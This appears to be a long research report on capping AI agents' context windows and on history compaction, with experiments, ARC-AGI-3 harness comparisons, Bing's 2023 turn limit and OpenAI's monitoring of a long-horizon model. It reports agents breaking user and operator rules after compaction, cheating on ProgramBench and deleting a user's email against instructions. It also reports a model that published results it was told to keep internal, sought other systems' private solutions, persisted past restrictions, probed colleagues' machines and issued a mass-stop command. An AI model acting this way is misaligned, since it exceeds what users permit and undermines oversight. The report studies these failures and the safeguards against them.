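Software repair suffered least, for a reason that matters for a cap. The researchers also restarted agents with no history, giving them only the task and whatever was in the environment. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, grouped by how far the original run had got. The rows with a summary are averages over the twelve models.

| What the agent had when it restarted | After 25% | After 50% | After 75% |
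| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Repair: untouched code, no history | 48.5 | 35.5 | 15.6 |
| Repair: code as the first run left it, no history | 66.7 | 58.1 | 71.9 |
| Repair: code as the first run left it, and a summary | 64.0 | 72.7 | 86.1 |
| Search: no history | 26.9 | 15.4 | 7.4 |
| Search: a summary | 52.9 | 42.6 | 34.6 |

An agent with no record of its earlier steps still finished 72% of the repairs interrupted at a late stage, because most of the work was already in the code. A search changes nothing on the web, so the summary has to include every candidate and dead end. The later a search is interrupted, the more the summary has to include and the fewer actions the agent has left to recover what was lost.

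On this evidence, a cap would restrain research agents much more than coding agents. Jiang, Brbic and Moor found the opposite in *RECAP*, where smaller windows hurt their agent's performance less in search than in software repair. But they had trained that agent to summarise, and they limited its tokens instead of its actions. A search agent may lose little if it can repeat some of its searches.

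### Missing facts and premature conclusions

To find out what went wrong in the summaries, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol list what the agent needed to know at each interruption and look for those items in the summaries. The lists averaged 28 items. The summaries preserved 69% of the items, omitted 25% and distorted almost 6%. People checked only a subset of the model's judgments.

Omissions and distortions seem to affect agents differently. Among the failed runs, agents whose summary lacked an important fact were 18 percentage points more likely to repeat finished work. Summaries that presented an open question as settled appeared in 57% of the failed runs that ended early and 46% of those that ran out of actions. The analysis covers only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often successful runs started from equally faulty summaries.

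In one search task, the agent had to name a girls' school that had merged with a boys' school in the 1990s to form a new school with a Latin name. Just before the interruption, it had found Emmanuel College in Australia, formed by such a merger in 1991. "Emmanuel" is Hebrew, and in the original run the agent kept looking until it found Veritas College in South Africa. When the agent instead continued from a summary by GLM 5.3 Flash, which put Emmanuel College under the heading "Answer Identified", it submitted the wrong school two actions later.

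Some summaries recorded the doubt about Hebrew, but most of the agents that read them settled on another school that didn't fit. Only two of the twelve summaries led to the right answer, and both had kept other possibilities open. One of those successes is doubtful because the agent found a web page that reproduced the test question. The original agent had also been searching for gold-rush towns by mistake, and the summaries presented this as a clue even though it wasn't in the question.

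Compaction can also fail for more mundane reasons. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe training a 122-billion-parameter model to work at a command line. In one training campaign, the requested summary length didn't match the available context, and 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed, so the harness fell back on a short fragment of the history. The agents then repeated earlier work, their average number of turns rose from 22 to 30, and more of them ran out of time.

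That failure rate reflects a faulty setting, so it doesn't measure how well models summarise, but it is useful evidence of what an agent does when it loses most of its memory. These agents took more actions than before, and the training run kept producing attempts and rewards as if nothing were wrong. Yang and colleagues warn that a rising number of turns can therefore mean either useful extra work or a loss of memory. Someone monitoring a capped agent would have the same difficulty telling the two apart.

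### Dropping text without rewriting it

A harness can avoid distorted summaries by shortening the history with fixed rules instead of a model, as *CliffCompaction* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026) does. When the history reaches a set length, the harness keeps the instructions and the most recent turns in full. From the older turns, it deletes every tool result longer than 500 characters, cuts each piece of reasoning to 300 characters and reduces each tool call to its name and main arguments. At the next compaction, it deletes the shortened part, so it never shortens the same text twice.

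In the invented example of the coding agent and the billing software, the harness would eventually delete the module's 9,000-token text but keep the command that opened it. The agent can repeat the command if it needs the module again.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, with the cost in brackets.

| Model and method | Full history | 32K | 16K | 8K |
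| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Kimi K2.6, summaries | 59.2 ($0.40) | 58.4 ($0.24) | 55.5 ($0.26) | 43.0 ($0.60) |
| Kimi K2.6, CliffCompaction | 59.2 ($0.40) | 61.4 ($0.24) | 61.4 ($0.19) | 50.0 ($0.25) |
| GLM 5.1, CliffCompaction | 49.8 ($0.54) | 53.2 ($0.34) | 54.3 ($0.27) | 44.9 ($0.19) |

With a 16K limit, both models did at least as well as with their full history, at about half the cost. The scores vary by several points between runs, so it is safer to conclude that the limit did no harm than that it helped. At 8K, both models did worse and summaries became expensive. For Kimi K2.6, they cost more than keeping the full history.

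Nguyen and colleagues think that an agent reading a mostly accurate summary tends to assume nothing is missing, so it doesn't go back to the files. If the text is plainly gone, the agent has a reason to read it again.

The method also worked in much longer sessions. On KernelBench, which tests how well agents write faster code for graphics processors, agents worked through more than a million tokens with a context limit of 128K. Their code ran 2.23 times as fast as the baseline after 200 steps and 3.58 times as fast after 400, so they were still improving it after losing all direct record of their early work.

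In all these tests, the work is saved in files or can be repeated by running a command. The method would probably do worse on a search in which the agent has to remember why it rejected fifty candidates. The method may not suit every model either. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested a harness that deleted all earlier reasoning before summarising. On PaperBench, which asks agents to replicate machine-learning papers, the deletion lowered GPT-5.4's score from 0.59 to 0.43 but didn't hurt Claude Opus 4.6.

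### When forgetting helps

A long history contains the agent's mistakes as well as its progress. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether models make more mistakes when they can see their earlier ones. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. In every turn, the model had to look up one word's number and add it to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong.

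The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect after an error-free history, got worse when it contained errors. This loss of accuracy could matter a great deal over a long task, because errors compound. A model that never recovers from an error has a 50% chance of completing ln(0.5) / ln(p) steps, where p is its accuracy per step. Lowering accuracy from 99% to 98% halves the number of steps from about 69 to about 34. An agent that clears its history might avoid some of the loss in accuracy.

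However, Sinha and colleagues found that reasoning models were not affected by their earlier mistakes. Most current agents use such models, so a short window probably gives them less of this benefit. But the experiment tested simple addition, where every error is the same kind. A reasoning agent could still follow a mistaken plan from its own notes, as agents did after reading that the school had been found.

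Compaction can also help by making a model reread what the agent overlooked. In one *CompAct-Bench* search, an agent had spent 145 rounds looking for the publisher of an article about a literary critic. Its history ran to about 700,000 characters, and it had no candidate. The right article had appeared in the results in round 22, but the agent had never opened it.

When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the summary, it picked out that result and an obituary that identified the critic, Chinua Achebe. It marked the answer as unconfirmed, and the agent checked it in three actions, whereas the original run had needed 49 more. Ten of the other eleven summaries didn't mention the article, but the agent still mostly succeeded with them, apparently because a short list of failed candidates was easier to work from than hundreds of pages of search results.

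### Rules disappear more easily than the work

Task scores are a poor measure of whether an agent still follows its instructions. Salle and colleagues ran agents in a coding harness and varied the context length at which it summarised their history, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each did about equally well at every length. The older GPT-5.3-Codex fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 on PaperBench at 160,000 tokens.

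The researchers then checked whether the summaries kept the task's rules. In ProgramBench, agents rebuild a program without seeing its source code, and the first message forbids copying the original, using the internet or submitting anything derived from the original. The harness replaced that message along with the rest of the history, so a rule survived only if the summary repeated it. On average, the first summary omitted 0.9 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.9 and the fifteenth omitted 2.4. Once a rule had disappeared, later summaries couldn't restore it. Part of the increase may reflect which models produced the later summaries, if those that compact most often are also the worst at keeping rules.

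Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.5 rules per summary, compared with 1.8 for GPT-5.4 and 2.7 for GPT-5.3-Codex, even though the harness prompted them for constraints that should persist. Agents cheated on ProgramBench, but they began before the first compaction, so lost rules can't explain why they started.

Real users' instructions survived more often. In 44 recorded coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that the next summary kept 81% of the users' 269 instructions. It lost only 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often infer from its files what it is building, but it can't learn from them that the user wanted to approve each change.

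*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether agents break rules that they lose when their history is compacted. Each agent received a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and then did routine work until the harness compacted its history. It then received a request that it could fulfil only by breaking the rule. With the full history, none of the seven models broke the rule. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of cases, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5.

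When agents break a rule after compaction, it is mostly because the summary left the rule out. Three other models judged whether the summary still contained the rule in 81 of the compacted cases. Agents never broke the rule when the summary kept it, but broke it in 40% of the cases where the summary omitted it. The choice of summariser mattered more than the choice of agent. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of cases when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's.

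When Chen reduced the permitted length of the summary from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company policies, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 for actions that models often refuse anyway, such as deleting a production database. A cap would therefore mainly weaken the rules that an operator or user adds, and leave most of the restraint that comes from training in place.

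These scenarios were short and artificial, with deliberately severe compaction, and each model was tested on only 27 cases per condition. But other work also finds that rules get lost. Salle and colleagues cite a test, mostly of open-weight models, in which users' constraints survived only about 17% of the time. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) reports losses with every model family tested, even though the prompt included an instruction to keep every safety rule word for word. Simple truncation also lost rules.

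In a well-known real-world case from February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, reported that an agent kept deleting mail from her inbox against her instructions, and she blamed compaction. Both the events and the explanation are her own account. Her explanation is at least plausible, but confirming it would require examining the summary the agent was working from, because an agent can also ignore an instruction that is still in its window. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) includes an inbox experiment that illustrates the same danger, in which a system takes an action the user had explicitly forbidden.

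### Less obedient before less active

As a developer lowers an agent's context limit, the agent may start breaking its operator's rules well before it stops completing its work. Kimi K2.6 solved as many command-line tasks with a 16K limit as with its full history. But a lower limit forces more compactions, and the agent can lose a rule in each one. In the experiments by Salle and colleagues, the two GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run with a limit of 160,000 tokens. With a limit of 32,000 tokens and the same amount of text, they would have to compact at least five times as often, or 75 to 140 times.

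None of these experiments shrank the window step by step while measuring both work and obedience in the same agent, so the order in which the two decline is an inference. That order seems likely for coding agents, because their work is on disk and their rules often exist only in the conversation. It would not hold for every task, since a research agent might lose its evidence as quickly as its rules.

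Operators can prevent much of the harm by keeping rules out of compaction or restoring them afterward. Chen found no increase in violations when the rule was in the system message, which the harness never compacted. Restoring the rule after every compaction also reduced violations to zero in the main test and took about 47 tokens, less than 1% of even an 8,000-token window. CliffCompaction always keeps the system prompt and the first message in full, which protects any rules they contain.

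Rules that a user adds later are harder to protect. CliffCompaction discards them within two compactions, and a harness can preserve such a rule separately only if it recognises it as a rule. "Leave the invoices folder alone for now" might be a lasting prohibition or a temporary request. A regulator would therefore find it hard to test whether a harness restores the right instructions.

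## One model, two ways of keeping its history: the ARC-AGI-3 results

Most compaction experiments change the summariser, the training or the window. A 2026 comparison on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games changed only how the harness handled the model's history. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with one method and 99.9% with the other.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs tests for AI, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the test has 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models and 55 private games for a competition. Each game shows a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move, but gets no explanation of what the keys do or how to win. Later levels combine rules from earlier ones, so a player who forgets a rule has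 to discover it again.

The score depends on how many actions the model takes compared with people who had never seen the game. If a person needs h actions for a level and the model needs a, the model scores (h/a)² for that level, plus a small bonus if it beats the person. Taking 100 actions where a person takes 10 therefore earns 1%. Later levels count for more, and a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. In a game with six levels, a model that completes five can score at most

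(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) / (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) = 15 / 21 = 71.4%

Reasoning doesn't count as an action, so a model that has forgotten a rule can think again without lowering its score, but repeating an experiment does lower it. At launch, at least two people had solved each game, and the best model scored 0.5%.

### What the official harness discarded

The official harness gave models no tools. With each request, it sent back earlier boards and the model's visible replies, but not its private reasoning. Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages. A board takes 4,096 characters, so the conversation could hold at most about 42 boards at a time.

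ARC Prize at first attributed the low scores to how the models reasoned. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces from the two models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth it had observed another key pouring paint, but it never inferred that it should rotate the container and then pour. Truncation can't explain this failure, because six boards fit easily within the limit.

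OpenAI suspected that the harness caused much of the trouble. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a version of the harness that kept the model's private reasoning and compacted the history instead of truncating it. The model could then use its earlier reasoning and no longer had to work out the game again before every move. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

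This version's window was also limited, to 175,000 tokens instead of 175,000 characters. The two limits are nearly the same here because most of the text is game boards, and each cell is one token for OpenAI's models. The gain therefore didn't depend on a longer window, even though the retained reasoning now took up some of the space.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted the method. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he allows general settings available to every customer, but not harnesses built for the benchmark. He acknowledged that using different settings for different providers makes comparisons less equal, but found this acceptable if ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost.

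### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how ARC Prize tested the model with both methods in September. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes of its choice in its visible replies. Astra's notes were unusually dense. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" to record a planned series of moves. The Provider Adapter harness uses the provider's own features. For Astra, these features keep its private reasoning, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and compact long conversations.

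The table gives scores on the semi-private games and total costs rounded to the nearest hundred dollars. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it replies.

| Reasoning effort | Standard, score | Provider Adapter, score | Standard, cost | Provider Adapter, cost |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
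| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Astra scored higher at its lowest setting with the Provider Adapter than at its highest setting with the Standard harness. ARC Prize runs each evaluation only once, so the small differences between the Provider Adapter scores mean little.

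In the last row, where reasoning effort was set to none, Astra's score still rose by 61.5 points, even though it presumably produced little private reasoning for the harness to keep. Compaction therefore probably accounts for most of the gain at that setting. Oddly, Astra also did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning effort than with low effort. It may have done its thinking in its visible replies, which the harness kept. ARC Prize doesn't test either explanation.

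The Provider Adapter also cost less at every setting. Across public and semi-private games, it was about 3.7 times as fast, and it used 49% fewer tokens on the games that Astra solved with both methods. As with chunked reasoning, developers therefore have a financial reason to adopt it.

A better model can raise the score, as can better carry-over. GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8%, while Astra reached 62.7% without the provider's features. Some of that improvement may come from better notes. If so, restricting carry-over would become less effective as models improve.

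### Testing the features separately

Neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize published a score with only one of the two features. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, separated them for another model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, on four public games. He started with the Standard harness and replaced truncation with summaries. He then removed the instruction inviting the model to include anything it wants to carry forward. The last version, the Provider Adapter, also lacks that instruction but returns the model's private reasoning.

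| Game | Standard | Summaries and invitation to take notes | Summaries only | Provider Adapter |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| FT09 | 18.1 | 100.0 | 18.1 | 100.0 |
| SB26 | 5.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| R11L | 6.5 | 11.2 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| CD82 | 6.9 | 41.1 | 13.0 | 73.0 |
| Average | 9.2 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 71.8 |

Summaries alone closed 43% of the gap between the two official harnesses, and summaries with the invitation closed 86% without carrying over any private reasoning. Notes and retained reasoning may therefore partly substitute for each other, since both can preserve conclusions the model has already reached.

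Lencevicius stresses that these shares are very uncertain because each score comes from one run. An earlier run of FT09 with summaries only scored 71.4 instead of 18.1, and counting it would raise that column's average to 49.7. Two runs of the same game in the Standard harness scored 58.2 and 18.1. He also chose games with a large published gap, and the summaries started at 175,000 tokens by Gemini's count, later than the Standard harness begins to drop messages. The results suggest that replacing truncation with summaries helps on its own, but they don't reliably show how much.

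His second experiment has a clearer result. A model sees a fact early in a task and later has to choose it from ten options, after a 24,000-token window has dropped the message that contained it. OpenAI's small gpt-6-luna chose correctly in all 200 cases when it could look the fact up again, but in only 15 of 200 when it couldn't, which is about chance. With its full history it was always right. Claude Haiku 5.5 chose correctly in all 200 cases when it could look the fact up and in none when it couldn't. Capping the window hurt accuracy only when the fact wasn't available somewhere else.

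Inviting gpt-6-luna to take notes raised its success rate only from 7.5% to 28.5%. Its notes contained the fact it needed in about a fifth of cases, and it always answered correctly when they did, so the difficulty was in identifying in advance what it would need.

The short window also cost about three to four times as much as the full history, although it used fewer tokens. Providers charge less for the opening part of a prompt if it hasn't changed since the last request, and dropping the oldest messages changes it. The same effect may explain part of the Standard harness's higher cost for Astra.

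### Changing the size of the window

OpenAI changed how the harness kept the history but kept the window about the same size. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied both. Its harness gives a coding agent a log file of every action and the resulting board, which the agent searches with ordinary commands or programs it writes itself. In one game, the log grew to more than 320,000 lines.

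On the 25 public games, with at most 500 actions per game, GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2% with the log and 24.0% without it. Both agents compacted their history at 244,000 tokens. When Fox and colleagues lowered that threshold to 64,000 tokens, enough for about 15 boards, the agent with the log scored 44.3%, which is within the variation between runs. The agent without the log did worse with each reduction. Kimi K3, an open model, showed the same pattern when they lowered its threshold from one million tokens to 100,000. Its score changed by at most 0.3 points with the log and fell by more than five points without it.

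Keeping the log raised GPT-5.5's score by about 17 points, and with the log kept, shrinking the context window by almost three quarters did not measurably lower the score. This is the most direct evidence that carrying history over can matter more than window size, although each smaller window was run only once.

The log helped only when the agent could search it efficiently. When GPT-5.5 could read the log but had no other tools, it scored 23.1%, no better than the ordinary coding agent without a log. A text-search tool raised the score to 27.2%, and adding Python raised it to 38.3%. An operator who wanted to restrain an agent with a short context window would therefore have to consider the agent's tools as well as its storage.

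These games probably make carry-over easier than most long projects do. ARC Prize notes that the games have deterministic mechanics and closed-ended goals. Once an agent has worked out what a key does, it can record the rule in a single line and test it against every earlier move in the log. An agent may need to keep far more history than a list of rules in a scientific investigation, where evidence may conflict, or in a software project, where the client may change the requirements halfway through.

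A lack of carry-over seems to hurt more as a game goes on, though the completion rates don't establish this. In ARC Prize's published runs of Gemini 3.8 Flash on the public games, the Standard harness completed 39 of the 47 early levels it reached (levels 1 and 2) and 15 of the 26 it reached from level 4 onward. The Provider Adapter completed 47 of 50 early levels and 63 of 75 later ones. Lencevicius cautions that a run stops at the first level it fails, so these rates largely reflect where each run ended.

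### High scores from outside harnesses

Several groups have reported nearly perfect scores on the public games using harnesses of their own:

- Fox and colleagues scored 94.6% with Claude Fable 5 and up to 2,000 actions per game. Taking the better of two runs for the games they repeated raised this to 97.4%.
- Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, report 99.2% with the same model, which scored 58.7% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding harness. Their agent writes each game's rules as a program, checks it against all earlier moves and uses it to plan.
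- Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Claude Opus 5 with a harness based on the log method of Fox and colleagues.

ARC Prize doesn't routinely verify results of this kind, and it keeps public-set scores off its official leaderboard. Designers can study the public games before they build a harness, and ARC Prize has published a program that scores 100% by replaying human moves. In ARC Prize's early tests, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Some newer models may also have learned about the public games in training, since they came out after the benchmark.

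Strands Agents compares its 99.95% on the public games with Opus 5's official score of 30.16%, but official scores come from the semi-private games, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of the harness. It's also unclear which set is harder, because ARC Prize's paper describes the public games as easier and its current testing policy describes them as harder. Strands Agents gives Astra's score as 99.99%, while ARC Prize reports 99.9%. Its claim that an NVIDIA harness scored 100% is second-hand.

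The comparison by Zeng and colleagues is more informative because it uses the same games for every harness. Across four configurations of three models, scores were 1.2% to 20.2% in ARC Prize's basic harness, 45.4% to 62.3% in the developers' coding harnesses and 86.1% to 99.2% in Schema. Better storage explains only part of that gain, since the other harnesses also let the models run code and Schema adds planning and checking. On the ten longest games, replacing the program of rules with prose notes lowered Opus 4.8's score from 72.9% to 58.8%, so what an agent records, and in what form, can matter as much as having storage at all.

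### Who controls what carries over

A provider that wanted to restrain agents could withhold the features it controls. Providers already decide whether a model's private reasoning is kept between turns, and the rules differ between models. *Think or Remember* (2026) reports that before GPT-5.6, OpenAI by default kept reasoning only for the current turn, and that it now keeps reasoning from all earlier turns where it can. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 keeps reasoning from the latest user turn and has a switch for keeping more. If a provider hides the reasoning and stops returning it to the model, customers can't reconstruct it.

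They can replace much of it, though. The summaries that helped Gemini contained no private reasoning, and a customer can request such summaries from almost any model. A log file is even easier to get, because the customer's own program writes it. The code that Strands Agents published appears to create a new agent for each batch of moves, so only files carry over from one batch to the next. With this setup, Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts across the 25 games.

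As with an exemption for documents, a provider could enforce storage limits in its own products but not on customers who run their own harness, because their stored notes reach the model as ordinary text. To block those notes reliably, the provider would have to stop customers from sending back anything the model had written earlier, which would also prevent ordinary conversations.

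## How Microsoft and OpenAI responded to failures in long sessions

In February 2023, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine was giving strange and sometimes rude replies in long chats, so Microsoft ended each chat after five questions and cleared the history. OpenAI had a more serious problem in 2026, when a model that could work alone for very long periods took actions nobody had authorised. OpenAI still let the model work for long periods, but changed how it trained and supervised it.

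### Five questions per chat

For each reply, Bing sent a language model the user's message, the recent conversation, Microsoft's instructions and the top search results, as Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) explains. The prompt therefore usually grew as the chat continued.

Problems appeared almost as soon as outsiders could use the new Bing. In *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, Microsoft told testers that in chats of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or give unhelpful replies in a tone the company hadn't intended. Fortune (2023) repeats a Washington Post example in which the chatbot said it felt "betrayed and angry" on learning that the user was a journalist.

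Microsoft said the failures happened because a very long chat could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Clearing the history directly addresses the confusion. It helps with tone only because, according to Microsoft, provoking the model took a lot of prompting, and there isn't room for that in a short chat.

Microsoft first considered a tool that would let users clear the context themselves. On 17 February, in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, it instead announced a fixed limit of five turns per chat and 50 per day for each user, where a turn is one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, Bing asked the user to start a new topic, and the old context had to be cleared "so the model won't get confused".

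This cap counted turns, not tokens. Microsoft wanted to limit the conversation's history rather than the length of prompts. In the same month, it planned to send the model four times as much search material for questions with factual answers, such as figures from financial reports.

Microsoft began raising the cap within a week:

| Date in 2023 | Turns per chat | Turns per day |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
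| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| The following week | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| Later | 30 | 300 |

Microsoft first raised the limits after a backlash on social media, described in Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. In *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions*, the company acknowledged that many testers wanted longer chats back. The daily limit of 100 turns followed on 24 February, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023). For the March increase, Microsoft's Yusuf Mehdi cited "steady progress with quality of experience" in a post quoted in Neowin's *Bing Chat increases individual chat turns sessions from 8 to 10* (2023). Microsoft promised further increases in its release notes that week, and in later notes it announced a rise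 from 20 turns to 30.

### What the cap cost and whether it worked

Microsoft defended the cap with usage data showing that the vast majority of testers found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. If a question and its reply count as two messages, 50 messages make 25 turns. Microsoft didn't publish how many chats ran from six to 24 turns, so its figures leave out the people the cap affects most.

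Those users had to re-enter the context themselves. Someone planning a holiday might settle the dates, the budget and the airport in five questions, then have to type it all again in a new chat to ask about hotels. Bing wrote no summary for the next chat, so the cap was stricter than most limits researchers have tested on agents. At first, ordinary web searches also counted toward the daily limit.

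The five-turn cap also made it harder for Microsoft to study the problem, because outside testers could no longer produce long chats. The company said its internal tests would not typically include such long and intricate chats, and that it had opened Bing to outside testers to find unusual cases like these.

The cap must have prevented the failures that appeared only after 15 questions, since no chat could reach that length. Its wider effect is unclear because Microsoft published no count of bad replies before and after, and was changing the product daily. Microsoft also built a system for measuring harmful content, in which one program played the user in simulated conversations and GPT-4 labelled the results, but it gave no figures from that system for long chats.

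Microsoft eventually raised the limit to 30 turns, twice the length at which it had first seen trouble. Mehdi's comment suggests that it did so because the system had improved, rather than because it had decided to tolerate some bad replies. In its April 2023 account of Bing's safeguards, Microsoft still listed the turn limit as its remedy for "conversational drift" but said it was evaluating other approaches. The limit seems to have been a quick way to contain the problem while engineers worked on the model and its instructions.

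The Bing case is weak evidence about agents because Bing searched the web and wrote replies, while a person chose every next step. A cap on conversation length that stops a chatbot from becoming rude in its fifteenth reply may do little to limit an agent that can write notes and continue in a new context window.

### A model built for long runs

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found a better arrangement based on a rescaled grid, with about

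n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs

where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks toward zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that this would be true of every arrangement. The model proved him wrong by constructing arrangements, for infinitely many values of n, with at least

n^(1 + δ) pairs

where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, showed that δ can be 0.014. For 10¹⁰⁰ points, n^0.014 is about 25, so the improvement is small even at enormous sizes, but it keeps growing, which the conjecture had ruled out. Outside mathematicians checked the proof, which uses algebraic number theory that few had expected to matter for this problem.

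OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on 20 July 2026, describes it as a general-purpose model designed to work autonomously for very long periods. According to the report, the model caused trouble when OpenAI's staff used it for other work.

In one case, the model posted the results of an experiment on a public website, although its user had told it to share them only inside the company. In another, it tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted for the problem it was working on. The model often kept trying when it met a restriction, in the first case for about an hour, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user.

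OpenAI quickly closed the public post, but the harm was already difficult to reverse because other participants in the same public contest had seen the method and used it in their own entries, including one that another company's model produced. The disclosure was minor, but it would have been much worse if the file had contained customers' records.

OpenAI could hardly have limited session length as Microsoft did, because its model was meant to keep working for long periods. Most Bing users got their answers within five turns, so a short limit affected them little. A limit strict enough to prevent the OpenAI model's hour-long unauthorised attempt might also have prevented its proof. OpenAI doesn't disclose the size of the model's context window or how it keeps its history, so it's unclear how much the attempt or the proof depended on a long window. Chunked reasoning might have been enough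 for the proof, and an agent that compacts its history could continue an unauthorised attempt across several short windows.

Exempting mathematics from a cap would not have separated the two uses either, because the same weights produced the proof and the incidents. The differences were the task and the access that staff had given the model.

### Pause, monitoring and limited return

OpenAI paused internal access to the model and used the incidents to write new tests. Its earlier tests had missed these failures, partly because developers had designed them for models that worked for shorter periods. The company now argues that a test should match the length of real runs as well as the kind of work. It found that improving the model on the new tests also made it behave more safely in actual use, though it published no scores.

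The larger change was to monitor whole runs. Many controls check one action at a time, so they can miss harm done through a series of actions that each look acceptable. For example, if an agent may read a customer list, save files and send email, a check on each action could approve all three even if the agent was sending the list to a stranger. OpenAI's new monitor reviews the run as it develops for signs that the model is getting around a user's constraint or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to let the work continue. OpenAI also made it easier for users to see what the agent had done in a long session.

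Such a monitor also needs a long context window. If the important step happened 300,000 tokens ago, a monitor with a 32,000-token window has to rely on a summary or a search of the log, and either could miss the step. OpenAI doesn't describe how its monitor processes long runs, but capping every model's context would probably make this kind of supervision harder. A regulator might therefore have to exempt monitors, which would again require distinguishing between uses of the same general-purpose models.

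Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a few situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. The replays couldn't reproduce each incident exactly, because the model's behavior varies from run to run and OpenAI couldn't fully rebuild the original conditions.

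The "low severity" category includes some uncomfortable cases. In one, without a good reason, the model explored other running machines and tried unsuccessfully to reach some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop on the machine it was using. The command timed out before it took effect, so that incident may have been minor only by chance.

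OpenAI then restored limited internal access. By 20 July, it had reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since access resumed. It had made the first version of the monitor deliberately cautious and was still reducing unnecessary interruptions, the main drawback of this approach for users.

All of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which trained the model, chose the situations to replay and judged the severity of the results. The company doesn't give the number of runs, incidents or false alarms, so outsiders can't calculate how often the model misbehaved or how much the safeguards reduced the rate. OpenAI also changed the training, the monitoring and the users' controls together, so even if behaviour improved as much as it suggests, the report doesn't show which change was responsible.

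### Remembering instructions over a long run

OpenAI found that its models were "worse at remembering instructions on long rollouts", meaning long runs. When it trained the new model to remember instructions better, the model stayed aligned for longer. Developers usually value long-context skill because it lets an agent do more work, but here it helped the agent keep to its user's wishes, which bears on whether shortening context makes agents safer.

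OpenAI gives no figures and doesn't explain what caused the forgetting. Two possible causes have different implications for a cap. The model may use an instruction unreliably when it is far back in the context window, or compaction may remove the instruction, which is how Summer Yue explained the deletion of her email.

If the instruction is still in the context window, training on long sequences could teach the model to keep using it, but a cap on the length of training sequences would limit this.

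If compaction causes the failures, a developer could train the model to copy rules into its summaries, even under a cap. That would require rewarding the agent for keeping rules as well as for finishing the task.

A harness can restore fixed rules in every context window, as in Chen's experiments, so trained memory probably matters most for instructions that nobody marked as rules, such as a passing remark halfway through a project.

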